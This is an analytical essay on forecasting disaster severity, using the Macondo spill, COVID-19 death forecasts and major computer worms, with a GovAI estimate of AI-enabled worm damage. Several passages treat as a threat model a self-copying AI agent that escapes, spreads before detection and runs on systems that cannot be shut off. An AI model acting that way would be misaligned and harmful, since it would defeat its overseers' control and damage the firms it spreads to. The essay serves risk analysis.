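BP technicians and government scientists estimated the amount of floating oil from the size and appearance of the slick, then worked back to a rate of 5,000 barrels a day. About a third of floating oil evaporates or otherwise disappears within days, and some of the oil never reached the surface. BOEM notes that scientists found plumes of oil underwater during this spill, although earlier research had suggested that nearly all oil from a deep blowout would rise. The trade magazine ISHN reported that the later estimates relied on models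 of the reservoir and on pressure readings that scientists could take once the well was closed. Those methods measured the source directly and gave a total of 4.9 million barrels, plus or minus about 10 percent.

A forecaster who knew from the start that the well would flow for 87 days, but believed the estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, would have predicted 435,000 barrels, less than a tenth of the official total. Someone who saw only the rising estimates might have wrongly concluded that the leak was growing and chosen a reference class of spreading harms. The same confusion is likely in the first week of an AI incident. If the number of firms known to be affected rises from three to thirty, the agent may be spreading, or investigators may be discovering break-ins that happened on the first day.

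Politics may also have affected what the public heard. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed, wrote in its final report that the nation did not learn the full scope of the disaster for weeks. The Associated Press (2010) reported that the commission's staff had earlier criticized the administration for erroneous early estimates and for blocking scientists who wanted to tell the public how bad the spill could become. According to Winerman, writing for PBS, officials replied that the interior secretary and a Coast Guard admiral had said publicly in early May that the worst case could exceed 100,000 barrels a day. That was at least twenty times the official estimate of late April. A forecast range would have needed to include both figures.

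The final total depends on whether it includes captured oil. The government estimated that 4.9 million barrels left the well. BP's equipment captured about 800,000 of them, so about 4.1 million entered the Gulf. In January 2015, a federal court calculating the maximum civil penalty used 4.0 million barrels for the total discharge and 3.19 million for the oil that reached the environment. Comparing the court's 3.19 million with the government's 4.9 million, as people sometimes do, overstates the difference, because only the government's figure includes captured oil. Like for like, the court's figures are about a fifth lower.

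### Flow multiplied by duration

In June 2010, while the well was still leaking, the regulator issued a notice requiring operators to describe how a blowout could unfold and to estimate a worst-case discharge, the most oil an uncontrolled well could release. The notice applied to new drilling plans and those already submitted. It rescinded parts of a 2008 notice that had limited how much of this information operators had to provide.

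BOEM later prepared its own Gulf-wide analysis of a catastrophic spill. Its analysts based a daily flow rate on well tests and the highest rates at Ixtoc I and Macondo, then multiplied it by their estimate of how long crews would need to stop the flow.

| | Shallow water | Deep water |
|---|---|---|
| Flow per day | 30,000 barrels | 30,000 to 60,000 barrels |
| Duration of flow | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 4 months |
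| Total spilled | 0.9 to 3 million barrels | 0.9 to 7.2 million barrels |
| Past case used as the model | Ixtoc I: 3.5 million barrels in 10 months | Macondo: 4.9 million barrels in 87 days |

In deep water, the time needed to complete a relief well sets the upper limit on a spill's duration. BOEM estimates two to four weeks to move a rig to the site and three to four months for the whole effort, including drilling. If conditions allow a capping stack, clearing the debris and installing the stack should take two to four weeks. The volume range starts at a month of flow, so it excludes spills capped sooner. A cap installed after two weeks would limit the spill to between 420,000 and 840,000 barrels.

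This method replaces a list of past totals with two quantities that engineers can study separately. It also makes the forecast much narrower. The top of the deepwater range is eight times the bottom, whereas the two totals at issue before the spill, 4,600 barrels and 3.5 million, differ by a factor of several hundred. The relief well also provides a physical reason for the harm to stop by a certain date, which a curve fitted to past durations does not. A limit on how long AI agents could run would need to be based on an equally concrete procedure.

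The limit is not absolute, though. Ixtoc I, the model for BOEM's shallow-water case, leaked for more than three times as long as the longest duration in that case, and its total exceeded the top of the range. The excess was small only because the flow averaged around 12,000 barrels a day, far below BOEM's assumed 30,000, after crews had pumped heavy mud and metal balls into the well to slow it. For a repeat of Ixtoc I, BOEM's duration was too short and its flow rate too high, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

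The next blowout may be contained sooner, because responders are better equipped now. Two industry groups keep capping stacks ready for the Gulf. In 2012, one of them carried its stack nearly 200 miles offshore, lowered it through almost 7,000 feet of water, attached it to a dummy wellhead and pressurized it. The test showed that a crew can deliver the equipment, but it is weaker evidence that the crew could cap a damaged well with oil and gas rushing out of it. A forecaster should therefore keep some probability on durations beyond four months.

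BOEM also doesn't assign probabilities to its ranges. The analysts say they are describing what a catastrophic spill could do, not predicting its likelihood or volume. Someone who needs an average, or the chance of exceeding five million barrels, has to estimate separately how likely each duration and flow rate is. Taking the middle of the range would mean assuming that long and short spills are equally likely.

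### How rare such a spill is

Before the spill, two of the regulator's analysts, Zhen-Gang Ji and Walter Johnson, had worked on its *Oil-Spill Risk Analysis* (2007), which put the chance of at least one platform spill above 1,000 barrels in the central Gulf at 94 to 96 percent over 40 years. After the spill, Ji, Johnson and Wikel tried to estimate how likely a similar catastrophe was to happen again. In *Catastrophic Oil Spill Analysis* (2014), they applied extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the largest observations to estimate the chance of even larger ones, to spills from US offshore drilling.

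Any such estimate is based on very little data. Between 1964 and 2014, US offshore drilling produced one spill above a million barrels. If these spills occur at random with a constant average rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average time between them runs from about 9 years to nearly 2,000. Extreme value theory can narrow this range by using the sizes of the other large spills, but only if the curve that fits spills of 50,000 barrels also holds for spills a hundred times larger. Curves fitted to ordinary wildfires did badly on extreme ones.

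The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) now uses separate methods for spills below 1,000 barrels, spills of 1,000 barrels or more, and catastrophic spills of more than a million barrels. It uses extreme value theory only for the last group. This separation keeps thousands of small leaks from dominating the estimates for the few disasters. But BOEM defines the groups by final size, which nobody knows on the day a well blows out. A forecaster that day has to estimate the chance that the spill will become catastrophic, and the best clues are early observations, such as whether crews can still reach the well's controls.

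### A leak that lasted for years

A forecaster who has learned from Macondo to worry about duration could give it too much weight. In 2004, Hurricane Ivan set off an undersea mudslide that toppled a Taylor Energy platform off the mouth of the Mississippi. Observers have reported oil at the site nearly every day since, and BOEM still described the leak as ongoing in 2021, by which time it had lasted about twenty times as long as Ixtoc I.

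Estimates of the flow vary even more than they did at Macondo. The federal *Offshore Incident Archive* gives an average of just over 2 barrels a day on the surface during seven months of flights that began in September 2014. Estimates from later surveys ranged from less than 0.1 to 108 barrels a day. Engineers eventually installed a system to collect the escaping oil, and it caught 25 to 31 barrels a day.

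If the leak had run at the collected rate for 16 years, it would have released about 146,000 to 181,000 barrels. Macondo released that much in about three days. Even at 108 barrels a day for all 16 years, the leak would have released about an eighth as much as Macondo.

The comparison also shows the risk of taking duration from one class and damage per day from another. A leak that lasted 16 years, as Taylor Energy's did, at Macondo's early flow of 62,000 barrels a day would release more than 360 million barrels. That total is unrealistic, because nobody would let such a leak run that long and the well's pressure would fall long before then. People tend to work hardest to stop the fastest leaks, since severe leaks attract ships, money and political attention. Forecasters who combine two classes should therefore check that the long durations didn't come from incidents that were mild enough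 to neglect.

BOEM treats the Taylor Energy leak as a series of smaller spills because it thinks this better reflects the environmental impact and the response required. That may well be right for planning a clean-up, but anyone who uses such a list to estimate how long leaks last will find many brief spills instead of one very long one. Volume is also an incomplete measure of harm. The 1967 pipeline leak released about as much oil as the Taylor Energy leak might have, but within 13 days, and BOEM says nobody recorded significant environmental effects.

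### The defence of the typical spill

The figure of 4,600 barrels was a defensible description of the typical large spill. About 94 percent of all spills in the Gulf were smaller than one barrel, and even among large spills, sizes in the thousands of barrels were far more common than sizes in the millions. A forecaster who predicted about 4,600 barrels whenever a spill passed 1,000 would usually have been closer than one who predicted four million.

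The agency also had legal support. US regulations had once required a worst-case analysis when information was missing, but in 1986 the government dropped that rule and instead required agencies to consider low-probability catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. Even before the change, courts had accepted reviews that left out the largest spills. In the early 1980s, an Alaskan village argued, citing Ixtoc I, that the regulator should have studied a spill above 100,000 barrels. The trial court found that the village hadn't shown how the effects would differ from those of a 10,000-barrel spill. The appeals court upheld the result, reasoning that the regulator could consider larger spills later, when drilling was closer and more was known about the site.

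The appeals court had excused a rough early review because a more specific one would follow, but the agency never did the more specific review for Macondo. It approved BP's exploration plan in April 2009 under categorical exclusions, which exempt routine activities from further environmental analysis. It had written these exclusions in 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling became widespread. The Council on Environmental Quality found that reviewers did not analyze blowouts at this stage because the lease-sale review had already covered them.

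Another objection to the defence is that the typical spill size was a poor basis even for estimating how much oil the leasing programme would spill on average. The five-year plan assumed nine large spills over 40 years, totalling 29,700 barrels, which Macondo released in about half a day. Even a 1 percent chance of a Macondo-sized spill over those 40 years would add 49,000 barrels to the expected total, more than all nine assumed spills.

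The typical spill is the right guide for a harbour deciding how many skimming boats to keep ready, or for officials estimating how often oil from ordinary accidents will reach a particular beach. Regulators need to use the worst plausible spill when they decide whether a deepwater well can go ahead without its own review, what equipment must be available before drilling starts, and how large a bill the operator must be able to pay. Similarly, an AI company can staff its security desk for typical incidents, but it needs to consider the longest ones before it lets agents run on systems that it can't shut off.

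Before the Macondo blowout, one office in the agency compared BP's worst-case projection of 162,000 barrels a day with the company's response plan, in which BP claimed it could handle 300,000. The agency's environmental reviewers, meanwhile, worked from the earlier studies. Over the 87 days, BP captured an average of about 9,000 barrels a day at the well, although crews also burned, skimmed and dispersed oil at sea. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which now oversees offshore safety, won't let drilling begin until it has decided that the operator has access to adequate equipment for containing a blowout. In *Worst Case Discharge Analysis*, Buchholz, Krieger and colleagues (2016) estimated how much oil the worst blowouts could release. This was the first task in a review of the industry's spill equipment that the bureau commissioned.

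## Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in early 2020

The harm from an epidemic grows as infections multiply, whereas the flow from the Macondo well was fairly steady even as estimates of it rose. When a new coronavirus began to spread from Wuhan, China, in January 2020, forecasters had to estimate its death toll while infections were still increasing, and they disagreed about which past outbreak it resembled.

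The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal years) worldwide in 2020 and 2021. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites that estimate and an official US count of more than one million deaths.

### The outbreaks forecasters had in mind

| Earlier outbreak | Deaths |
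|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | 774 to 916 worldwide |
| 2009 flu | 8,000 to 18,000 in the US, 152,000 to 575,000 worldwide |
| Seasonal flu, winter of 2019–20 | 22,000 to 55,000 in the US |
| 1918 flu | 17 million to 100 million worldwide |

The worldwide tolls come from Cirillo and Taleb, the US toll for 2009 from The Spectator Australia, and the seasonal flu estimate from *A fiasco in the making?* (Ioannidis 2020). The new virus was compared with SARS because SARS was its closest well-known relative and health workers had contained it, with seasonal flu because it was familiar, and with the 2009 flu because it was the most recent pandemic. Experienced modellers drew parallels with 1918 early on, according to *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner 2020). The death tolls of the 1957 and 1968 flu pandemics, about 2 million and 1 million, fall between those of 2009 and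 1918.

The forecast also depended on whether a forecaster took the final death toll from the reference class or the ratio of that toll to an early count. About two months after the first recorded US case, the 2009 flu had caused an estimated 87 US deaths, while the coronavirus had caused more than 1,000 at the same stage. Someone who used the final toll of the 2009 flu would have forecast 8,000 to 18,000 US deaths from COVID-19. That toll was 92 to 207 times the flu's two-month count, so someone who applied the ratio to the coronavirus's count would have forecast at least 92,000 to 207,000 deaths. This was still far too low, but more than ten times as high as the first forecast.

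### An estimate of 10,000 US deaths

Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, complained in a mid-March article for the health news outlet STAT that governments were making drastic decisions without knowing how many people had the virus. He argued that the official fatality rate of 3.4 percent was meaningless because most tests went to people who were already very ill.

He started instead from the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship under quarantine off Japan, where nearly everyone had been tested. Seven of the 700 infected people had died, or 1 percent. Many of those aboard were elderly, so he adjusted for the younger US population and got 0.125 percent. Seven deaths is a small sample and some patients might still die, so he widened this to a range of 0.05 to 1 percent.

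Ioannidis assumed a fatality rate of 0.3 percent, a mid-range guess, and that 1 percent of Americans, or 3.3 million people, would catch the virus. That gives about 10,000 deaths, which he said would be too few to stand out from the normal uncertainty about deaths from flu-like illness.

He gave evidence for the fatality rate but not for the infected share, which acted as a cap. The table shows how many US deaths would follow from other assumptions.

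| Share of Americans infected | 0.05% of them die | 0.3% die | 1% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1,650 | 9,900 | 33,000 |
| 13 percent | 21,000 | 129,000 | 429,000 |
| 60 percent | 99,000 | 594,000 | 1.98 million |

If only 1 percent of Americans catch the virus, the highest fatality rate in his range produces 33,000 deaths. To cause a million deaths, the virus would have to kill 30 percent of the people it infected. The actual toll was over a hundred times his figure. Raising the fatality rate to the top of his range explains a factor of only 3.3, so the remaining factor of 30 or more has to come from the number of infections.

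The 13 percent row comes from his own comparison with flu. He put the number of flu-like illnesses that season at 36 to 51 million, or 11 to 15 percent of the US population. If he had also taken the infected share from seasonal flu, he would have estimated more than 100,000 deaths.

Ioannidis saw that the stopping point mattered. The US had counted 68 deaths by March 16, and he wondered whether they would become 680, then 6,800, and asked, "How can we tell at what point such a curve might stop?" New York State projected that infections would double nearly every three days. Deaths growing at that pace would pass 10,000 in about three weeks, after just over seven doublings. The estimate of 10,000 deaths could hold only if the spread had almost stopped by then. By the end of June, the US had counted about 122,700 deaths.

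In the journal version of their paper, Ioannidis and colleagues said that 10,000 deaths was one of two extreme scenarios. In the other, the virus infected 60 percent of the world and killed 1 percent of those people, or more than 40 million. Their stated message was that nobody knew. Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair* also described the original article as giving a range. The range included the outcome, but the article treated its two ends differently. Ioannidis based the low figure on a "mid-range guess" and said he did not espouse the high one. He gave no probability for either, so a reader couldn't turn them into a forecast.

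His figure for the fatality rate looks much more accurate than his figure for the share of people infected. Science News' *Cruise ship outbreak helps pin down how deadly the new coronavirus is* reported another analysis of the ship, which suggested a rate of about 0.5 percent in China. One million deaths is also about 0.3 percent of the US population, so 0.3 percent may be close if the virus eventually infected nearly everyone, although vaccines made later infections less deadly.

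### The case for expecting extremes

On January 26, seven weeks before the STAT article, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020), in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, argued for restricting travel before anyone knew much about the virus. They expected early estimates to be too low for several reasons. People travelled more than in past epidemics, so the virus would spread faster than history suggested. A small sample of patients can easily miss the few "superspreaders" who infect many others. Deaths come later than diagnoses, which makes a new disease look less deadly than it is.

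The note gives no death toll, and its argument doesn't depend on one. If there is a reasonable chance of a global pandemic, and restricting travel early would do much less harm than a pandemic, it makes sense to act before the forecast is precise. But Norman and colleagues went too far in claiming that practically all the uncertainty was about how much worse the outcome could be. Ioannidis pointed out that testing missed mild cases, which made the disease look deadlier than it was. By March this was probably the larger error, since the official fatality rate was several times the estimates from the ship.

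In April, Cirillo and Taleb put numbers on the tail using their list of 72 epidemics. To get a finite average with world population as the cap, they took three steps:

1. They replaced each toll *Y* with *Z* = *L* − *H* × ln((*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)), where *L* is the smallest toll they counted and *H* is the world population of 7.7 billion. This barely changes the tolls on record. The largest, 137.5 million for the Black Death, becomes about 138.7 million. But *Z* goes to infinity as *Y* approaches the whole population, so the new values have no cap.
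2. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the tail of a distribution, to the values above 200,000 deaths. That left 25 epidemics. The fit gave an α of about 0.62.
3. They converted the fitted curve back to real deaths, with the cap in place, and calculated the average.

They call the result the shadow mean because it includes disasters that are possible but haven't happened. For epidemics above the threshold, the shadow mean was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a plain average of 13.9 million for the 25 epidemics.

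Halving the cap would lower the shadow mean by about a quarter, even though the cap is more than fifty times the largest toll on record. The exponent α is also uncertain. It ranges from about 0.47 to 0.91 within one standard error, and Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data could bring it above 1.

### Criticism of the historical data

Some of the death tolls on the list are very rough. Estimates run from 75 to 200 million for the Black Death and from 17 to 100 million for the 1918 flu. The sources include Wikipedia's list of epidemics. The COVID-19 entry, 133,500 deaths, dates from before the pandemic was over and is less than a hundredth of the later estimate. The Black Death, the 1918 flu and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian together account for almost three-quarters of all the deaths on the list.

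Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by randomly changing every death toll by up to 20 percent, 10,000 times, and then by removing up to seven epidemics at random. In both tests α stayed below 1. Twenty percent is small compared with the ranges in their table, but they report that the conclusions also hold with all the low estimates or all the high ones.

Ioannidis and colleagues raised a more serious objection, that the list contains the 72 most noticed outbreaks in history and is therefore badly biased towards large ones. It has no epidemic originating in sub-Saharan Africa before 1920. They suspected that thousands of outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths went unrecorded, and noted that most of the 72 were local epidemics. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) replied in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that they study the largest cases on purpose, so missing small ones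 hardly matters. They also drew random sets of 30 epidemics from the list and got similar exponents each time. Resampling the list can't reveal a systematic gap like the missing African epidemics, but they are right that leaving out small outbreaks has little effect on estimates of the tail.

The missing outbreaks matter more for early forecasts than for later ones. Five of the 72 epidemics, or 7 percent, killed more than 15 million people. If 2,000 smaller outbreaks above 1,000 deaths are missing, the true share is about 0.2 percent, and the average toll falls from 4.9 million to under 200,000. That makes a huge difference to a forecast made when a new outbreak has killed a thousand people. By June 8, 2020, COVID-19 had killed about 410,000 people. Twenty-one epidemics on the list passed that number, and five of those killed more than 15 million. Historians are much less likely to have missed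 epidemics with over 410,000 deaths, so by June the reference class supported roughly a one in four chance of a toll as large as the actual one.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, questioned the choice of curve. He found that a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite average, fits the whole list well, and that a power law fits about as well only for the 21 largest epidemics. The power law's estimated exponent also rises with the threshold, as it would if the data were lognormal. When he generated artificial data from the fitted lognormal, its statistics looked just like those of the real epidemics.

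A finite average can still be large. With Corral's fitted values, the average is about 25 million deaths per epidemic, or about 14 million with a cap at world population. Both are higher than the 7 million that Cirillo and Taleb got for the whole list.

### The dispute over single-number forecasts

According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), two forecasting researchers asked Ioannidis and Taleb in June 2020 to write essays for simultaneous publication on whether forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. Both teams later published longer versions in the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

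Ioannidis and colleagues thought that forecasting had failed and that better data, more open models and constant revision would fix some of the problems, while Taleb and colleagues thought that forecasters had been wrong to offer single numbers at all. Even if α is about 1.13, which makes the average finite, it takes 10^14 observations to estimate that average as reliably as 30 observations would for a normal distribution.

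Uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected death toll as well as widening the range. For example, suppose 100 people have died and a forecaster expects deaths to grow at a continuous rate of 10 percent a day for 60 days, which gives a total of about 40,000. If the true rate is 8 percent, the total is about 12,000, and if it is 12 percent, the total is about 134,000. These two rates are equally far from the forecast rate, but the average of their totals is about 73,000.

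The two sides disagreed less about single-number forecasts than their tone suggested. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that serious modellers never summarize a skewed distribution with one number and instead use the full range of probabilities. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb that "point forecasts are close to useless" but added that "distributional forecasts are really hard."

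Later reviews support Gelman on both counts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. While the large waves were growing, the ranges that should have contained 95 percent of outcomes contained fewer than half. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did no better than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. Predicting a pandemic's final toll is harder than making these case forecasts.

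Taleb and colleagues accept that one can forecast the chance of passing a given death toll, but they consider such forecasts of little use for managing risk, because they don't show how much worse things could get beyond that point. Two epidemics could be equally likely to kill more than 100,000 people, even if one would reach 150,000 deaths after passing that threshold and the other 50 million. Forecasting the chance of passing each of several thresholds, up to tens of millions of deaths, partly answers this objection.

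Ioannidis and colleagues disagreed more deeply with Taleb and colleagues about when forecasters have enough evidence to stop worrying about extreme outcomes. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted extreme forecasts at the start of an outbreak but wanted to drop implausible ones as data came in. Taleb and colleagues replied that the tail stays the same however much people learn about the disease. That can't be right in general, since the chance of millions of deaths from the 2003 SARS outbreak became negligible once health workers had contained it. But Ioannidis and colleagues stopped worrying too early. In June 2020 they contrasted about 410,000 deaths from COVID-19 with more than 50 million from the 1918 flu, even though the COVID-19 pandemic had not ended. They did warn that later waves could kill millions.

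### Forecasts that were too high

Anyone who had treated SARS as the start of another 1918 pandemic would have overestimated its deaths by a factor of tens of thousands. In 1976, after a swine flu outbreak at an army base, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. No pandemic followed, and officials stopped the campaign after reports of a paralysing nerve disorder in some vaccine recipients.

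Ioannidis and colleagues list more recent overestimates. Modellers expected the 2009 flu to kill between 3,100 and 65,000 people in the UK, but it killed 457. New York's governor said in spring 2020 that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds for coronavirus patients, but on April 10 it had 18,569 in hospital. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. Overestimates can do harm too. Some patients with heart attacks stayed away from hospitals, and hospitals delayed treatments such as cancer care.

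Taleb and colleagues object that a frightening forecast may lead people to prevent the outcome, so its accuracy is a poor test. This is fair for some of the 2020 forecasts, but it could excuse almost any forecast of disaster. It is better to give separate figures for different responses. Imperial College's model for Britain, for example, projected 510,000 deaths without new measures and 20,000 with them. Others could then dispute the size of the measures' effect, as Ioannidis and colleagues did. A forecast for a continuing incident is hard to use or check unless readers know what response it assumes.

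### What the evidence could show by February

Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, extended the outbreak's own curve instead of choosing a past outbreak for comparison. They warned that the risks of forecasting too low and too high were far from symmetric. But the early curve alone couldn't distinguish an outbreak like SARS from a pandemic, because SARS also grew until health workers contained it. In the growth model, the early curve can be used to estimate the growth rate but not the containment rate.

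Whether responders could contain the virus depended largely on when patients became infectious. Suppose each patient infects 2.5 others, and health workers isolate every patient as soon as symptoms appear. If a tenth of infections happen before symptoms, each patient still infects 0.25 people and the outbreak dies out. If half of them do, each patient infects 1.25 people and it keeps growing despite perfect isolation. The dividing line is 40 percent. SARS was well below it, because patients were most infectious after they had become seriously ill. Norman and colleagues listed spread by people without symptoms as an important unknown in January, and reports over the next few weeks suggested that it was happening. (For a self-copying AI agent, the equivalent is how far it spreads before anyone detects it.)

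An outbreak that doubled every few days could stop at the 1 percent cap only if people contained it. If each patient infects 2.5 others when nobody is immune, growth stops by itself once 60 percent of people are immune, because each patient then infects only one other person. For growth to stop by itself at 1 percent, each patient would have to infect barely more than one person from the start, and the outbreak would grow very slowly. The estimate of 10,000 deaths therefore depended on the kind of success that health workers had with SARS, even though Ioannidis was comparing the virus with flu.

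Containment had to succeed almost everywhere, and by January 26 many countries had detected cases despite China's travel restrictions. If 20 countries each have an independent 90 percent chance of stopping their outbreaks, the chance that all of them succeed is only 12 percent. The spread wasn't decisive evidence, since SARS had also crossed several borders, but it should have lowered confidence that COVID-19 would be contained as SARS was in 2003.

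A forecaster in February could reasonably have thought containment more likely than not. Suppose she gave containment an 80 percent chance and a pandemic like those of 1957 and 1968 a 20 percent chance. The most likely outcome would then be a few thousand deaths, but the probability-weighted average would be about 300,000.

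## Computer worms and AI-enabled attacks that spread

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without its author having to break into each one. Worms spread like epidemics but can grow much faster. Infections by WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files around the world in 2017, doubled about every 1.2 hours, compared with about every three days in New York State's coronavirus projection.

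Worms are the obvious reference class for an AI agent that copies itself, because they also spread through computers unaided and the outcomes of the most famous ones are known. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reviews 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017. The list comes from a dataset by Tom Johansmeyer, who included attacks that hit a significant number of companies and that at least one public source blamed for more than $800 million of damage. It leaves out the Morris worm, which slowed or crashed many machines on the early internet in 1988, because that worm is too old. Since the list includes only worms reported to be very damaging, it can't be used to estimate how many worms did little damage.

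### What limited each worm

The four worms in the table spread without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link. The figures come from Halstead and Righetti.

| Worm | Machines infected | Speed and duration | What limited the harm | What remained | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | Reached 90 percent of vulnerable machines in ten minutes | It ran out of vulnerable machines | Clogged networks, but no damaged files | No reliable figure |
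| Conficker, 2008 | About 10 million | Stayed on some machines for years | Its owners never used it for a major attack | A large network of machines under criminal control | No reliable figure |
| WannaCry, 2017 | About 230,000 | Doubled every 1.2 hours for about seven hours | A researcher triggered a switch in its code | Encrypted files, and some slower encryption afterwards | $1 billion to $4 billion |
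| NotPetya, 2017 | About 670,000 | Faster than Ukraine's post office could shut its computers down | Its authors aimed it at Ukraine, and it spread only within networks | Wiped disks, many of them beyond recovery | $3 billion to $10 billion |

Slammer was close to a finite accident because it infected nearly every machine it could before most administrators had time to react. Its size therefore depended on how many machines were vulnerable and hardly at all on the response. Conficker infected more than forty times as many machines as WannaCry but did little damage, because the criminals who controlled it worried about prosecution. NotPetya did most of its harm inside the networks of organizations with some link to Ukraine, such as the shipping company Maersk, which had a Ukrainian accounting program on a single computer.

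An average over these four cases would mix a shortage of targets, criminals' caution, a lucky discovery and a deliberate choice of target. A forecaster would do better to ask which of these factors could limit the new incident. For example, an AI agent that escapes by accident has no criminal owner who might hold back out of caution, so Conficker is a poor guide to how much harm the agent will do.

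### If WannaCry had run for longer

Each copy of WannaCry checked whether a certain web address existed and left the machine's files alone if it did. Seven hours into the attack, a researcher registered the address for a small fee, which stopped most of the damage. Some machines couldn't reach the address, so encryption continued, but at a much slower rate.

Halstead and Righetti calculated what would have happened if the worm had kept doubling at the same pace, with no switch and none of the roughly 400 million vulnerable machines patched.

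| Extra hours of spread | Machines infected | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 230,000 | $2 billion |
| 2 | 737,000 | $6 billion |
| 4 | 2 million | $21 billion |
| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion |
| 12 | 248 million | $2.2 trillion |

WannaCry's actual loss is one draw from a very wide distribution. Four more hours of spread would have multiplied the loss by about ten. If responders need seven hours on average to find a kill switch like WannaCry's, and their chance of finding it is the same every hour, a worm that has already run for seven hours has a 56 percent chance of running for at least another four.

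Seven hours is also nearly six doubling times, far more than the 1.44 at which the cap starts to determine the average loss in the growth model.

Halstead and Righetti doubted the larger figures in their table. The worm would have slowed down as it ran out of machines to infect, and companies would have had more time to patch their systems or unplug them. Losses might also grow more slowly than infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work. In 2019, the insurance market Lloyd's published scenarios for a similar worm, with losses between $85 billion and $193 billion and infections on 1.5 to 3.6 percent of the world's computers. Halstead and Righetti concluded that the worst plausible versions of WannaCry and NotPetya would have cost around $100 billion in 2017. They treated about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm released today,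 because defences have improved since then.

That limit is a judgement, and it lies below Lloyd's own worst scenario. *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* summarizes a survey of 93 cybersecurity experts by CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, and Munich Re, a reinsurer. Most respondents thought a severe attack could infect a quarter of all systems worldwide, about seven times the share in Lloyd's worst scenario. According to ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests*, the respondents considered it extreme but not impossible for malware to infect 5 percent of the world's systems within 12 hours.

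### Where the loss figures come from

Published losses for older worms are too unreliable to use. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, and Johansmeyer's dataset lists $65 billion. A forecaster who averaged the dataset would be treating SoBig, a worm for sending spam, as several times more damaging than NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti traced many of the largest early figures to Mi2g, a security firm that kept its model secret and, according to its critics, profited from the attention its large numbers attracted. They wouldn't be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

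For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti relied mainly on an academic study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found eight firms outside Ukraine that had reported losses totalling $1.8 billion. They also estimated that companies further down the supply chain had lost $7.3 billion in revenue, by comparing them with similar companies that had no connection to the victims. The $9.1 billion total may be too high because rivals could have picked up some of the lost sales, or too low because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections were. A cruder method, which scales up a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5 percent of the country's GDP, gives $2.6 billion.

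Customers of the infected firms and others further down the supply chain bore about 80 percent of the $9.1 billion loss. Someone who forecasts severity by counting compromised machines will miss most of a loss like that.

No comparable study exists for WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti got their upper figure of $4 billion by assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. That figure is probably too high, since NotPetya did more damage to each machine. They got their lower figure of $1 billion by scaling up an estimate that the worm had cost English hospitals about £6 million. The UK health department's estimate for the health service was £92 million. Halstead and Righetti usually quote round figures of $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of three or four.

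### From past worms to future risk

In their GovAI study, Halstead and Righetti mainly aimed to estimate how much AI could add to the damage from worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. They chose these worms partly because two of them, WannaCry and NotPetya, may have been the costliest cyberattacks ever. Worms that only clog networks tend to do less lasting damage, and physical sabotage requires many more skills.

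Halstead and Righetti also think that plenty of people would release such a worm if they could. Individual hackers often released worms until about 2005, when better email filters and automatic updates made this much harder. The only worms in the dataset since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, and both used tools that an unknown group had stolen from the US National Security Agency and published in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti infer that the main obstacle is getting what they call an elite exploit, code that can remotely take control of more than 10 million machines without their users doing anything. AI would remove this obstacle if it could write such code for ordinary hackers.

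Their model divides attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each group, they multiply the chance that its members could build a data-damaging worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to release it. This gives a probability *p* for each group, and the chance of at least one attack in a year is

P(attack) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

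If one group has a 5 percent chance of attacking, another has a 20 percent chance and the rest have none, the chance of an attack is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24 percent. At $10 billion per attack, the expected damage would be $2.4 billion a year.

Halstead and Righetti compared a world without further AI progress with one where AI enables a quarter of individual professional hackers to write an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They assumed that anyone could download the AI models and that the models had no safeguards. In this scenario, AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

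Almost all of that increase comes from attack frequency. The model uses the same range of damage per attack, $1 billion to $150 billion, with and without the AI advance. Halstead and Righetti suggest that AI could make worms worse by removing coding errors or finding flaws that have no patch, but the calculation leaves these effects out. The bottom of the range is also lower than the $10 billion they propose for damage from a worm today. Their review of past losses and worst cases is therefore more useful for a severity forecast than their headline result.

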